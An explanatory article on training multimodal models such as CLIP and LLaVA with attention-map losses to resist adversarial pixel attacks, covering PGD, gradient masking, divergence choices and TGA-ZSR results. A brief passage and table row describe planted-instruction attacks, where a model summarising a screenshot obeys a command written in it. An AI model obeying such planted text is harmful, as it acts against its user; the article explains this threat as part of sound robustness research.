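# Attention maps as a training signal for robust multimodal models

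## What do attention, adversarial training and robustness mean in a multimodal model?

A multimodal model takes in more than one kind of data, which here means images and text. The models discussed here sort photographs by written labels, answer questions about a picture, or turn a camera view and an instruction into a robot's movements. Changes to the input that would not trouble a person can make them fail. One family of methods tries to prevent this by guiding the model's attention map, a picture of how much each region of an image counts. During training, these methods add an attention loss, a term that grows as the map departs from a target map. The target may come from human annotators, from the same image before an attack, or from another model. Researchers hope that a model will be harder to fool if its map stays on the evidence region, the part of the image that supports the correct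 answer. However, "attention map" and "harder to fool" each have several meanings.

### How the models combine images and text

Most current models first cut the image into square patches. An image encoder turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers that Vo (2026), in *From Pixels to Prompts*, calls a visual token. Text also enters as tokens, roughly one per word or part of a word. The models differ in where they combine the two kinds of token.

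CLIP, introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021), encodes images and texts separately. One encoder turns a whole image into a single vector, and another turns a text into a vector of the same length. The model compares the two vectors by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them. Its training data were 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. In each batch of N pairs, training raised the similarity of the N true pairings and lowered that of the N² − N false ones. To classify a photograph, a user writes a short text for each class and picks the class whose text is most similar to the image. This is called zero-shot classification because it needs no labelled examples of the classes. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, CLIP matched the original ResNet-50, an image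 classifier trained on 1.28 million labelled examples.

Fusion models let words and image regions exchange information before the model answers. In *LXMERT* (Tan and Bansal, 2019), an object detector supplies 36 objects per image. Five layers then use cross-attention to update each word's vector with information from the objects, and each object's vector with information from the words.

Large vision-language models put the image into the input of a language model. LLaVA, from *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), multiplies CLIP's patch features by a trained matrix, which gives them the same length as the language model's word vectors. *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024) describes how 576 patches become 576 visual tokens, followed by the question's tokens in the same sequence. Qwen 2.5 VL works in much the same way, according to the summary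 in *A failure of Imagination* (2026). Some models also compress the image. Gemma 3 divides an image of 896 × 896 pixels into 4,096 patches and averages them down to 256 visual tokens, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026). Each token covers 56 × 56 pixels, so an attention map over them cannot be finer than a 16 × 16 grid.

### Attention weights and the other maps

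Attention is the operation by which a transformer, the network design behind nearly all of these models, moves information between tokens. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, gave it the form now in general use. Each token i has a query vector q, and each token j has a key vector k and a value vector v, all computed with trained matrices. The attention weight of token i on token j is

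$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}$$

where d is the length of the query and key vectors. The output for token i is the sum of all the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. This formula, the softmax, makes the weights positive and makes them sum to one. If a word has scaled scores of 2, 1 and 0 against three patches, its weights on them are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Since the total is fixed, more weight on one patch means less on the others.

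Attention is called cross-attention when the queries come from the text and the keys from the image, and self-attention when both come from the same sequence. LLaVA's text tokens attend to the image through self-attention. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that in a language model that generates text from left to right, a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. LLaVA's image tokens come before the question, so they cannot attend to it. A map that depends on the question therefore has to come from the attention weights of the text tokens.

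Each layer of a transformer runs several attention operations in parallel, called heads, each with its own matrices. The original transformer had eight per layer. The four-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 has 34 layers, so one word of an answer produces a separate 16 × 16 map for every head in every layer. Getting a single map requires selecting heads or averaging over them. A large weight indicates where a token drew information from, but it does not prove that the answer depended on that information.

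For CLIP this kind of map is not available, because the text never enters the image encoder and no word has weights on any patch. Yu, Zhang and Xu (2024), in *Text-Guided Attention is All You Need for Zero-Shot Robustness*, whose training method TGA-ZSR tries to hold CLIP's maps steady under attack, use a similarity score. They take the patch features before CLIP pools them into one vector and multiply each by the text vector g(t) of the correct class:

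$$A(x) = f_g(x) \cdot g(t)^{\mathsf{T}}$$

The result is one number per patch. These numbers are arranged in a square, enlarged to the size of the image and normalised to form a text-guided map. Yu and colleagues call it text-guided attention, though the multiplication doesn't use attention weights.

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) measures how sensitive a model's score for a chosen class is to the feature maps of a late layer. It computes the gradient of the score with respect to those maps, which is how much the score would change if a feature became slightly stronger at a given position. Averaging the gradient over all positions gives one importance number per feature map. Grad-CAM then multiplies each map by its importance number, adds the results, and sets negative values to zero, so that only regions that support the class remain. The method works on convolutional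 networks without attention. On a photograph of a cat and a dog, it gives one map for "cat" and another for "dog".

These maps need not agree. A patch may closely match the text "dog" even though a small change to it would barely affect the score. So a claim that training "improved the model's attention" means little unless we know which map the researchers trained and which they inspected afterwards.

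### Attacks and adversarial training

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines an adversarial example as an input that is close to an original image by some measure of distance and that the classifier gets wrong. The usual measure is the largest change to any single pixel value, written ℓ∞, and the perturbation budget ε is the maximum change allowed. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and an ordinary image file stores them in steps of 1/255, so a budget of 1/255 lets the attacker move each value up or down by one step, a change nobody would see. Yu and colleagues tested the original CLIP model on 16 datasets with this budget. Its accuracy averaged 64.42% on unmodified images (clean accuracy) and 4.90% on attacked images (robust accuracy).

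The attack in that test was projected gradient descent, or PGD. It repeats one step many times:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + a \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)\right)$$

L is the model's loss, which is high when the model is wrong; a is the step size; and Π is the projection, which moves any pixel that has exceeded the budget back to the edge of its permitted range. Take a pixel with an original value of 120/255, a budget of 4/255 and a step size of 3/255. Suppose the gradient at this pixel is +0.02, which means that brightening it raises the loss. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so the pixel moves up by a full step to 123/255. That is inside the permitted range of 116/255 to 124/255, so the projection leaves it unchanged. If the gradient is positive again, the next step takes the pixel to 126/255 and the projection moves it back to 124/255. All the other pixels move at the same time,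 each according to the sign of its own gradient.

Adversarial training turns the attack into a source of training examples. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a minimum over a maximum:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

In the inner problem, an attacker looks for the perturbation δ, within the allowed set S, that most increases the current model's loss. PGD solves this approximately. The outer problem is ordinary training, which adjusts the parameters θ to reduce the loss on the perturbed images. Every PGD step requires another forward and backward pass through the network, so the procedure takes a lot of computation. For large models, researchers usually start from a pre-trained network and call the result adversarial fine-tuning. Adversarial training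 makes models more robust, but only partly. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues reported 46% accuracy against their strongest attack. Athalye and colleagues attacked the method again, with perturbations of up to 0.031 (about 8/255), and measured 47%.

Few defences have held up so well when retested. PGD can only find adversarial examples if the gradient points towards them, and a defence may spoil the gradient without removing the examples. This is called gradient masking. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) calls it one of the most common reasons why a defence looks effective and is later broken. It can happen by accident. When a classifier is extremely confident, its loss becomes so flat that the computer rounds the gradient to zero. PGD uses the sign of the gradient to decide how to change each pixel,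 so a zero gradient leaves the image unchanged. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found a published model in this state. Dividing its output scores by a constant, which changes none of its decisions, made the same PGD attack far more effective.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a single 2018 conference and found that seven relied on masked gradients. Their new attacks broke six of these completely and one in part. They also suspect masked gradients when a one-step attack beats an iterative one, when an attacker without access to the gradients does better than one with access, or when an attack still fails on some images even with no limit on how much it can change them.

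Papers in this area often use two stronger tests, the Carlini-Wagner attack and AutoAttack. The Carlini-Wagner attack uses optimisation to search for a small perturbation, with a loss that compares the score of the correct class with that of the best wrong one. AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein proposed, runs four attacks that need no tuning: two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one that searches for the nearest decision boundary, and one that uses no gradients. For all but two of more than 50 published classifiers, it found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported. It reduces the original CLIP's accuracy to 0.09% at a budget of 1/255. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for any new defence, not as the strongest possible attack. An adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the particular defence, may lower accuracy further.

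### Four kinds of robustness

Perturbed pixels are only one way for an input to go wrong.

| Robustness to | What changes | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Small pixel perturbations | Every pixel value, by at most ε, as an attacker chooses | A photograph of a dog looks the same as before and gets the label "truck" |
| Changed answer statistics | How often each answer is correct for a type of question | A model that saw mostly yellow bananas in training calls a green one yellow |
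| Distracting content | Backgrounds, objects or passages with no bearing on the task | A land bird in front of a lake gets the label "waterbird" |
| Planted instructions | Commands that someone has placed in the image or text | A model asked to summarise a screenshot obeys a sentence in it |

A model can be perfectly robust to one kind of change and do badly on another. Tan and Bansal report a baseline that answers questions about images using only the question. It scores 44.3% on VQA, a standard question-answering test, and 66.8% on the yes/no questions, compared with 72.5% and 88.2% for LXMERT. No pixel attack, however large, could lower the baseline's score, because the image isn't part of its input. But it would fail if the usual answers were no longer correct. A model can therefore have high robust accuracy while ignoring the image, and part of any model's score may come from answering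 from the question alone.

Making a model more robust to pixel changes can even make it less robust to background changes. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, tested twenty adversarially trained image classifiers. Ten were trained against ℓ∞ attacks, which limit the change to each pixel, and ten against ℓ2 attacks, which limit the overall size of the perturbation. They pasted objects onto new backgrounds and measured how much accuracy fell when the background came from a random class instead of the object's own class. Accuracy fell more than it did for normally trained classifiers in nine of the ten ℓ2 models and five of the ten ℓ∞ models. In the worst case they single out, the relative loss was 18.9%, compared with 9.7% for the normally trained network.

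Their explanation uses a linear model, in which the attack adds a penalty of ε times a norm of the model's weights on its input features. Suppose a background feature predicts the answer about as well as the object does, and the model splits a weight of 1 equally between the two. Under an ℓ2 attack, the split lowers the relevant norm from 1 to 0.71, so using the background reduces the penalty. Under an ℓ∞ attack, the relevant norm is the sum of the absolute weights, which stays at 1, so the background helps only if its signal is larger in scale than the object's and therefore needs less weight. The finding does not predict that a robust CLIP will rely on backgrounds, because adversarial fine-tuning of CLIP mostly uses ℓ∞ attacks, the milder case, and the twenty networks were pure image classifiers. It does show that robust accuracy is not evidence that a model has learned to ignore backgrounds.

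Planted instructions differ even more from invisible noise. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) puts them in a different family from perturbations that merely cause wrong outputs, and traces them to the ability to follow instructions that makes these models useful. An attacker can write a command in plain letters, which changes the image far more than any pixel budget allows. The model may read the command correctly and go wrong only by obeying it. Training on images with invisible noise includes no examples of that mistake. It is also unclear where a good attention map should lie in such a case, because a model asked what a sign says has to look at the sign, whether or not someone has written a command on it.

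## How is an attention map turned into a training loss?

In nearly every method, the attention loss is a weighted term added to the model's ordinary training loss:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \, D(A, T)$$

The training loss is L = L_task + λD(A, T). L_task is the ordinary loss, such as cross-entropy on class labels or next-token prediction. D measures the distance between the model's attention map A and the target map T, and λ sets how much that distance counts. Training backpropagates the gradient of D through A into the network, so A has to change smoothly with the model's parameters, as attention weights, text-guided maps and Grad-CAM maps all do.

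The value of λ, the weight on the attention loss, depends on the units of both losses, so comparing it across papers is not very useful. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki (2025), in *Direct Visual Grounding by Directing Attention of Visual Tokens*, fine-tune LLaVA-v1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL on tasks such as counting where two lines cross, and set λ to 1. Yang, Bhusal and Rastogi (2025), in *Learning to Look*, train small digit classifiers and start with λ at 8 on one dataset and 160 on another. Within one setup, the choice of λ does affect accuracy. On the line-crossing task, Qwen2.5-VL reached 62.6% accuracy without the attention loss, 67.0% with λ at 0.25, 70.2% at 1 and 67.8% at 1.5.

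### Where the target comes from

The most direct source for a target attention map is a record of where a person looks. *GazeAct* (Pani, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) recorded where 20 operators looked on a screen while they steered a robot, at 300 samples a second. Each gaze point becomes a Gaussian blob on the camera image, and each patch's target value is the share of the blob that falls inside it. The robot has three cameras but the operator sees one view at a time, so *GazeAct* uses depth and matching image features to project the gaze point into the other views. When the projection fails, it uses the centre of the image instead, so some of the targets don't reflect where the operator looked. Gaze is used only in the loss, so the trained robot needs no eye tracker.

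Clicks and boxes require less work from annotators. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki take points that annotators had placed at the centres of objects and mark the patch under each point. They use only the patches along the centre line of a box. For synthetic drawings they need no annotator, since the program that draws the lines can compute where they cross. Hu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Attention-Steered Vision-Language Models for Sign Language Translation*, run an automatic detector over every video frame and build a mask from the rectangles it finds around the face and hands.

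Another model can supply the target. Yang and colleagues give a vision-language model the word "digit" and use the map it returns to train their classifier. This saves annotation, but someone may still need to know the distractor in advance. In one of their datasets, a grey patch at the edge of each training image reveals the label, and their background prompts for that dataset include "corner patch". Yu and colleagues use the map that the frozen original CLIP produces for a clean copy of the attacked image. This target needs no annotation and is always available, but it keeps any flaws in the original map, including attention to the background.

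### Which map the loss reads

Researchers disagree about which of a language model's attention maps to train. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki take the attention weights of the last answer token, average them over the heads of each layer, and apply the loss at every layer, which gave the 70.2% above. Applying the loss only at the last layer gave 65.4%, and applying it only at four middle layers gave 63.0%, hardly better than no attention loss. Hu, Sun and colleagues found nearly the opposite in sign language translation, where two middle layers worked best and the final layers helped little or not at all. Each comparison used one model and one dataset, so neither supports a general rule.

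Averaging attention over heads allows individual heads to differ. An average of 0.7 on one patch could mean that every head puts 0.7 there, or that most heads attend only to that patch while the rest attend elsewhere. When Esmaeilkhani and Latecki made each head match the target separately, accuracy fell from 70.2% to 67.3%. One plausible reason is that heads do different jobs, and training them all to match the same map interferes with some of those jobs.

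### Measuring the distance

Suppose an image has four tokens and only the first shows the evidence. The model's attention weights on them are (0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4) and the target is (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1). The usual distance between two such distributions is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_i P_i \ln \frac{P_i}{Q_i}$$

The KL divergence is zero when P and Q are identical, and its value can change when they are swapped. With the model as P and the target as Q ("from model to target"), the four terms are −0.19, 0.14, 0.33 and 0.55, which add up to 0.83. With the target as P and the model as Q ("from target to model"), they are 1.36, −0.07, −0.11 and −0.14, which add up to 1.04.

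The gradients in the table matter more than these totals. They are taken with respect to the attention scores, which are the inputs to the softmax. Training moves each score in the direction opposite its gradient.

| | Token 1 (evidence) | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's attention | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Target | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Gradient, target to model | −0.60 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
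| Gradient, model to target | −0.28 | −0.03 | 0.08 | 0.22 |

For KL from target to model, the gradient is simply the model's weight minus the target's. For the other direction it is

$$A_i \left( \ln \frac{A_i}{T_i} - D_{\text{KL}}(A \,\|\, T) \right)$$

Because of the leading factor A_i, the gradient of KL from model to target is tiny on any token to which the model gives almost no weight. Suppose token 1 is the evidence and the model's weights are (0.001, 0.333, 0.333, 0.333). KL from target to model rises to 4.2, and its gradient on token 1 is −0.70. KL from model to target is only 1.2, and its gradient on token 1 is −0.008, about ninety times weaker. The target-to-model direction therefore penalizes missed evidence more heavily, and its gradient is largest when the model attends entirely to the wrong tokens.

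KL divergence from model to target mostly penalizes attention that lands where the target has almost none, and it penalizes incomplete coverage less than KL from target to model does. For example, suppose a question depends on two of four patches, so the target is (0.49, 0.49, 0.01, 0.01), but the model attends almost only to one of them, with weights of (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01). The loss is then 0.62 from model to target and 1.57 from target to model.

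Researchers have used both directions of KL divergence, sometimes for the same kind of target. Pani and colleagues compute it from the gaze target to the model, while *Gaze-Regularized VLMs for Ego-Centric Behavior Understanding* (2026) computes it from the model to the gaze target. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried both in *Attend to Evidence*, whose method, EASE, adds box-based targets to reinforcement learning. They found a small difference, with an average score of 81.8 from model to target and 81.0 from target to model.

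The Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids the choice by averaging the KL from each distribution to their midpoint, which makes it symmetric. It also stays finite when one distribution has a zero where the other doesn't, and it never exceeds ln 2, about 0.69. In the four-token example it is 0.21. *VAttnPO* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses the upper limit to turn the divergence into a similarity score between 0 and 1.

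The L2 distance is the square root of the summed squared differences, here 0.71. It works on any two maps of the same size, even if they don't sum to one, so it suits text-guided maps. Yu and colleagues use it for CLIP. Ranking losses are weaker still, because they penalise the model only when it orders two regions differently from the target. HINT, a 2019 method for answering questions about images, uses a ranking loss. In the example, the model ranks token 1 last instead of first. Weights of (0.28, 0.24, 0.24, 0.24) would satisfy a ranking loss, although they are far from the target.

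### Why a box makes a brittle target

A bounding box around a bicycle also contains the wall behind it. Its edges may be slightly off, and they rarely line up with the patch borders. Using the box directly as a target creates a hard mask, which gives equal weight to every patch inside the box and zero weight to the rest. The loss then trains the model to attend to the wall as much as to the wheels, and doesn't reward attention to useful context just outside the box.

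The zeros outside the box also make the KL divergence from model to target infinite. If the target is (1, 0, 0, 0), three of the terms divide by zero, and the softmax weights in those terms are always positive. Hu, Wang and colleagues avoid this by giving 10% of the target to a uniform distribution over all image tokens. In the four-token example, this would give a target of (0.925, 0.025, 0.025, 0.025) and a loss of 2.05. They also replace each box with a Gaussian that is strongest at the centre and fades towards the edges, so a small error in the box has little effect. Using a hard box instead lowered their average from 81.8 to 79.3, and leaving out the uniform part lowered it to 79.8.

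Smoothing the target attention map too much removes the training signal. Hu, Sun and colleagues split each frame into 64 tokens, divide the fraction of each token that the mask covers by a temperature, and apply a softmax. At a temperature of 0.5, a fully covered token gets about 7.4 times the target weight of an uncovered one, so if the face and hands fill eight tokens, those eight together get only about half of the total weight. This temperature gave the best BLEU-4 score (a measure of four-word overlap with a reference translation), 8.69, compared with 8.06 without the attention loss. At temperatures above 0.7, the score fell back towards 8.06.

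Another way to deal with coarse boxes is to leave the map unconstrained inside them. *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations* (Rao, Böhle and colleagues, 2023) compares four losses for image classifiers, using maps computed from the classifiers' features and gradients. The L1 loss, which sums the absolute differences between map and mask, pushes the map towards equal values everywhere inside the box. A per-pixel cross-entropy also raises the values inside but does not constrain those outside. RRR* only penalises values outside the box. Rao and colleagues prefer their own Energy loss, which rewards only the share of the map's positive values that falls inside the box, so the classifier can rely on the object without also having to use the background inside the box.

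Hu, Sun and colleagues applied almost the same loss to attention weights, and it lowered BLEU-4 from 8.06 to 7.81. Their background penalty is the total attention outside the mask. For a map that sums to one, this equals one minus the share inside, so the two losses differ only by a constant. The model had moved its attention onto a few foreground tokens, which satisfies the penalty perfectly but discards most of the hands and face. The kind of map probably explains the different result. A gradient-based map describes what a classifier used, whereas attention weights determine how much each patch contributes to the word being generated, so a patch with no weight contributes nothing. A target that spreads over the whole evidence region is therefore safer for attention weights.

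### The balance between image and text

In a large vision-language model, attention from each answer token is split between image tokens and text tokens. Most attention losses first rescale the image weights to sum to one. Suppose one model has raw weights of (0.002, 0.004, 0.006, 0.008) on four image tokens and 98% of its attention on text, while another has (0.08, 0.16, 0.24, 0.32) and only 20% on text. Both have the rescaled map (0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4), so they get the same loss. Adding a constant to all four pre-softmax image scores changes the total attention on the image but not the rescaled map, so the loss gives no gradient in that direction.

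The low figure is realistic. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki found that the last answer token placed 10.9% of its attention on the image in LLaVA-v1.5 and 2.3% in Qwen2.5-VL, averaged over layers. Their loss uses rescaled weights, so it controls how that 2.3% is distributed across the image but not whether the total increases.

An, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *NAS-PO*, separate the two quantities. They write the attention weight of response token t on image token j as

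$$a_t(j) = m_t \, \rho_t(j)$$

where m is the total attention on the image and ρ is its distribution within the image. Their loss compares m for every word of the response, but compares ρ only for words that attend to the image to a meaningful degree, because a word such as "therefore" has no correct place to look. Luo, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *From Narrow to Panoramic Vision*, train on something close to m alone. One of their loss terms falls as the average attention on image tokens rises, wherever in the image it lands, and another penalises attention to the system prompt, the fixed instructions at the start of the input.

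Choosing m is harder. Annotators can mark where the evidence is, but not what share of attention is right for a word. A small share may also be harmless, because the question's tokens can take in visual information in early layers and the answer can then get it from those tokens.

### Which examples the loss applies to

Many training examples have no target for the attention loss. Hu, Sun and colleagues add 984 hours of YouTube sign language video that has no target masks, and use only the translation loss on it. They also drop the attention loss whenever the hand and face detector fails. Rao and colleagues found that guidance still helped when only 1% of the training images had boxes. In adversarial training, Yu and colleagues use separately weighted terms for attacked and clean images. Yang and colleagues train on the attention loss alone for the first 11 or 13 of 30 epochs, then add the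 classification loss.

Reinforcement learning trains on wrong answers as well as correct ones, so a method must specify whether the attention loss applies to both. The model writes several answers to the same question, and a program scores each one. Training makes answers that score above the group average (a positive advantage) more likely and those that score below it (a negative advantage) less likely. Hu, Wang and colleagues apply the attention loss only to correct answers. An and colleagues apply it only to answers with a positive advantage, reasoning that a wrong answer may come from bad arithmetic after the model attended to the right place.

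*Reinforced Attention Learning* (Li, Qu and colleagues, 2026) uses the failures as well. Its loss is the advantage multiplied by the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the model's current attention and its attention when it wrote the answer. A positive advantage pulls the model back towards its earlier attention, and a negative one pushes it away. The divergence cannot exceed ln 2, which matters because pushing two distributions apart under KL could lower the loss without end. However, the push does not specify where the model should look instead. The pull is also limited, because at the start of an update the current and earlier attention are identical and the gradient is zero. The loss can therefore preserve attention that came with success, but it cannot direct the model to evidence it has never attended to.

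### Attention as a target, a reward or a guide to credit

All the losses above train the attention map directly, by sending a gradient through it. Attention can also serve as a reward. Besides their loss terms, Luo and colleagues give only correct answers a bonus, equal to the ratio of attention on the image to attention on the system prompt, averaged over the words of the answer. The ratio enters training only as a number, with no gradient through the attention weights, so training makes the words of high-ratio answers more likely and changes attention only as a side effect. The bonus also doesn't depend on where in the image the attention falls, so an answer produced with attention spread over an irrelevant background can get as large a bonus as one based on the evidence.

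A third use of attention maps is to decide how much credit each word of an answer gets. Standard methods give every word the same advantage, even words unrelated to the image. Zheng and colleagues first run the known correct answer through the model and record where the model attends in the image. They then score each word of a sampled answer by how closely its attention matches that record. Suppose an answer has an advantage of 1 and its three words have similarities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6. Subtracting the mean of 0.7 leaves 0.2, −0.1 and −0.1. With the adjustment at full strength, and ignoring a further one for each word's position, the words get advantages of 1.2, 0.9 and 0.9. The average is still 1, so the answer as a whole keeps the advantage based on the checker's verdict.

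An and colleagues apply the same idea to whole answers, alongside their attention loss. They multiply an answer's advantage by a factor that is larger when more of its words attend strongly to the image. Training then raises the probability of such an answer more if it is correct and lowers it more if it is wrong. Both credit schemes treat the attention weights as constants during the update, so they change how strongly the model learns from words it has already written but do not themselves train the map towards any target.

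## How does adversarial training keep attention stable under attack?

Perturbing an image's pixels to make a model mislabel it usually moves the model's attention map too. Yu and colleagues made text-guided attention maps for photographs before and after a PGD attack. In several of their examples, the clean map lies on an animal's head. After the attack, it moves to another object or the background, or fades away, although the two photographs look the same to a person. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Attention and Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Goodman, Li and colleagues (2019) had already found a similar effect in an image classifier, where an attacked photograph of a flower activated regions with no flower in them.

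These pictures suggest defending the model by penalising it during adversarial training when its map for an attacked image differs from its map for the clean one. But they don't show that the change in the map causes the wrong label. CLIP's label and the text-guided map both depend on how well the image's features match a text vector, so a perturbation that changes one will probably change the other. If the change in the map doesn't cause the wrong label, keeping the map stable may not prevent the error.

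### Pairing clean and attacked images

Goodman and colleagues start from ordinary adversarial training with PGD and add two terms. The first is logit pairing, an earlier method that penalises any difference between the logits (the class scores before the softmax) of a clean image x and its attacked version x + δ. The second does the same for maps:

$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + \alpha \, \| f(x) - f(x+\delta) \|_2 + \beta \sum_j \left\| \frac{Q^j_{\text{adv}}}{\|Q^j_{\text{adv}}\|_2} - \frac{Q^j_{\text{clean}}}{\|Q^j_{\text{clean}}\|_2} \right\|_2$$

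L_CE is the cross-entropy on class labels, and Q^j is the map at layer j, which reduces the network's activations at each position to a single number. The network is a ResNet with no text input and no attention weights, so the map shows only how strongly each region activates it. Dividing each map by its norm removes its overall scale and leaves only the relative strength of activation across positions.

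Both maps come from the network being trained, so nothing ensures that either map is good. A network that highlighted the same corner of every photograph would have a map loss of zero.

The main test used photographs of 17 kinds of flower and a 200-step PGD attack. Goodman and colleagues also measured the average activation on the parts of each flower that distinguish its kind. With a perturbation budget of 0.25, they found:

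| Training | Accuracy under attack | Activation on distinctive parts |
|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 55% | 0.44 |
| With logit pairing | 47% | 0.15 |
| With attention pairing | 41% | 0.56 |
| With both | 68% | 0.96 |

In the first experiments of this kind, a better attention map did not necessarily mean a more robust model. Attention pairing alone put more activation on the right parts of the flower than plain adversarial training did, but its accuracy was 14 points lower.

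These accuracies are weak evidence of worst-case robustness. The attacker knew the defence but not the defended network's weights, and built the attacked images on an undefended ResNet-101. The budgets were also very large. With the larger one, 0.5, an attacker can turn every pixel mid-grey, which makes all the photographs identical and limits any classifier to one correct flower in 17, about 6%. The network trained with both pairings still scored 50% at that budget, so the attack was far from the strongest possible.

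### How TGA-ZSR builds its loss

TGA-ZSR takes its target map from the frozen original model, so that the two maps don't both drift. Yu and colleagues keep two copies of CLIP's image encoder, one frozen and one in training. The text encoder stays frozen, so the text vectors don't change. For an image x, either image encoder gives a text-guided map A(x), the similarity of each patch to the text of the correct class. Their encoder, ViT-B/32, cuts a 224 × 224 pixel image into 32 × 32 pixel patches, so the map is a 7 × 7 grid before they enlarge and normalise it.

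In each training step, PGD first perturbs the image to raise the classification loss of the encoder in training. The attention refinement loss then compares the attacked image's map in that encoder with the clean image's map in the frozen one:

$$L_{\text{AR}} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_i \| A(x^i_a)_{\text{tar}} - A(x^i)_{\text{ori}} \|_2$$

Here x_a is the attacked image, "tar" marks the encoder in training and "ori" the frozen original. A further term, the attention-based model constraint, makes the same comparison for the clean image:

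$$L_{\text{AMC}} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_i \| A(x^i)_{\text{tar}} - A(x^i)_{\text{ori}} \|_2$$

The total is

$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + \alpha L_{\text{AR}} + \beta L_{\text{AMC}}$$

with α = 0.08 and β = 0.05 in the main experiments. L_CE is the cross-entropy of the attacked image against its correct label.

In an example photograph with four patches (a dog's head, its body, grass and sky), the frozen model's clean map is (0.9, 0.6, 0.1, 0.0). The encoder under training gives (0.2, 0.3, 0.8, 0.1) for the attacked image, with most of the weight on the grass, and (0.7, 0.6, 0.2, 0.1) for the clean image. The attacked map is 1.04 from the frozen map (the refinement distance), and the clean map is 0.24 from it (the clean distance). Because both distances are measured to the same frozen map, the triangle inequality means the attack can move the trained encoder's map by at most 1.04 + 0.24 = 1.28. Here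 it moves the map by 0.84. Lowering both losses therefore makes the map stable and keeps it close to CLIP's map from before training.

A model can still predict the wrong label when its attention map is stable. Yu and colleagues compute the map only for the correct class, so a perturbation could raise the image's similarity to "truck" without changing the "dog" map. The map is also normalised, so it doesn't change if every patch becomes half as similar to "dog". Only the cross-entropy term penalises these changes.

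### What the rival methods hold fixed

Yu and colleagues compare TGA-ZSR with three main competing methods, none of which uses attention maps. TeCoA, the first method for making CLIP's zero-shot classification robust, fine-tunes the image encoder with cross-entropy alone. This loss increases the similarity between an attacked image and the text of its true label, and decreases the image's similarity to the texts of other labels. It has no term to preserve what CLIP learned in pretraining about classes outside the fine-tuning set.

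PMG-AFT keeps TeCoA's loss and adds two terms guided by CLIP, according to *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025). These terms keep the features of attacked images close to those of the pre-trained model and are meant to help the model generalise on clean and attacked images. FARE uses no labels. It trains the encoder to keep its vector for an attacked image near the original CLIP's vector for the clean image, which protects clean accuracy in particular. The more recent *AGFT* (2026) falls between these two approaches, fine-tuning on attacked images with the pre-trained model's predicted probabilities as the target instead of a single correct label.

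Like FARE, TGA-ZSR takes its target from the frozen model, but it compares less information. FARE compares whole image vectors, which contain hundreds of numbers. TGA-ZSR compares only one number per patch, the patch's similarity to the correct text, so the patch's other features can change. Some robot policies also learn from a frozen model's attention map.

### Most of the gain comes from clean images

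Yu and colleagues fine-tuned every method on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, using a 2-step PGD attack with a budget of 1/255. Fine-tuning TGA-ZSR took three to four hours on a single graphics card. They then tested the methods on 16 datasets, ranging from pet breeds and aircraft to satellite images, using a 100-step PGD attack with the same budget. The averages below come from an extended version of the work, *Complementary Text-Guided Attention for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness* (Yu, Zhang and Xu, 2026).

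| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, PGD-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 64.42% | 4.90% |
| TeCoA | 45.81% | 28.06% |
| FARE | 59.85% | 18.25% |
| PMG-AFT | 46.60% | 32.51% |
| TGA-ZSR | 56.44% | 42.09% |

TGA-ZSR leads PMG-AFT by 9.58 points on attacked images and by 9.84 on clean ones. One of the 16 datasets is Tiny-ImageNet, which the models were trained on, but without it the lead is still about 9.1 points. The lead is less meaningful on some datasets. On EuroSAT, a set of satellite images in ten classes, TGA-ZSR's robust accuracy is 14.27%, not far above guessing. On PCAM, which has two classes, all the fine-tuned models score below 50%.

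Surprisingly, in the ablation comparing versions of the loss, most of the gain in robust accuracy came with the clean-image constraint, a term that uses no attacked images. Cross-entropy on attacked images alone gave 29.45% robust accuracy, close to TeCoA, which has essentially the same objective. Adding the refinement loss, which aligns the attention maps of attacked images and is central to the method's rationale, raised this to 31.71%, a gain of about two points. Adding the clean-image constraint raised it to 41.96%, a gain of just over ten points out of 12.5 in total.

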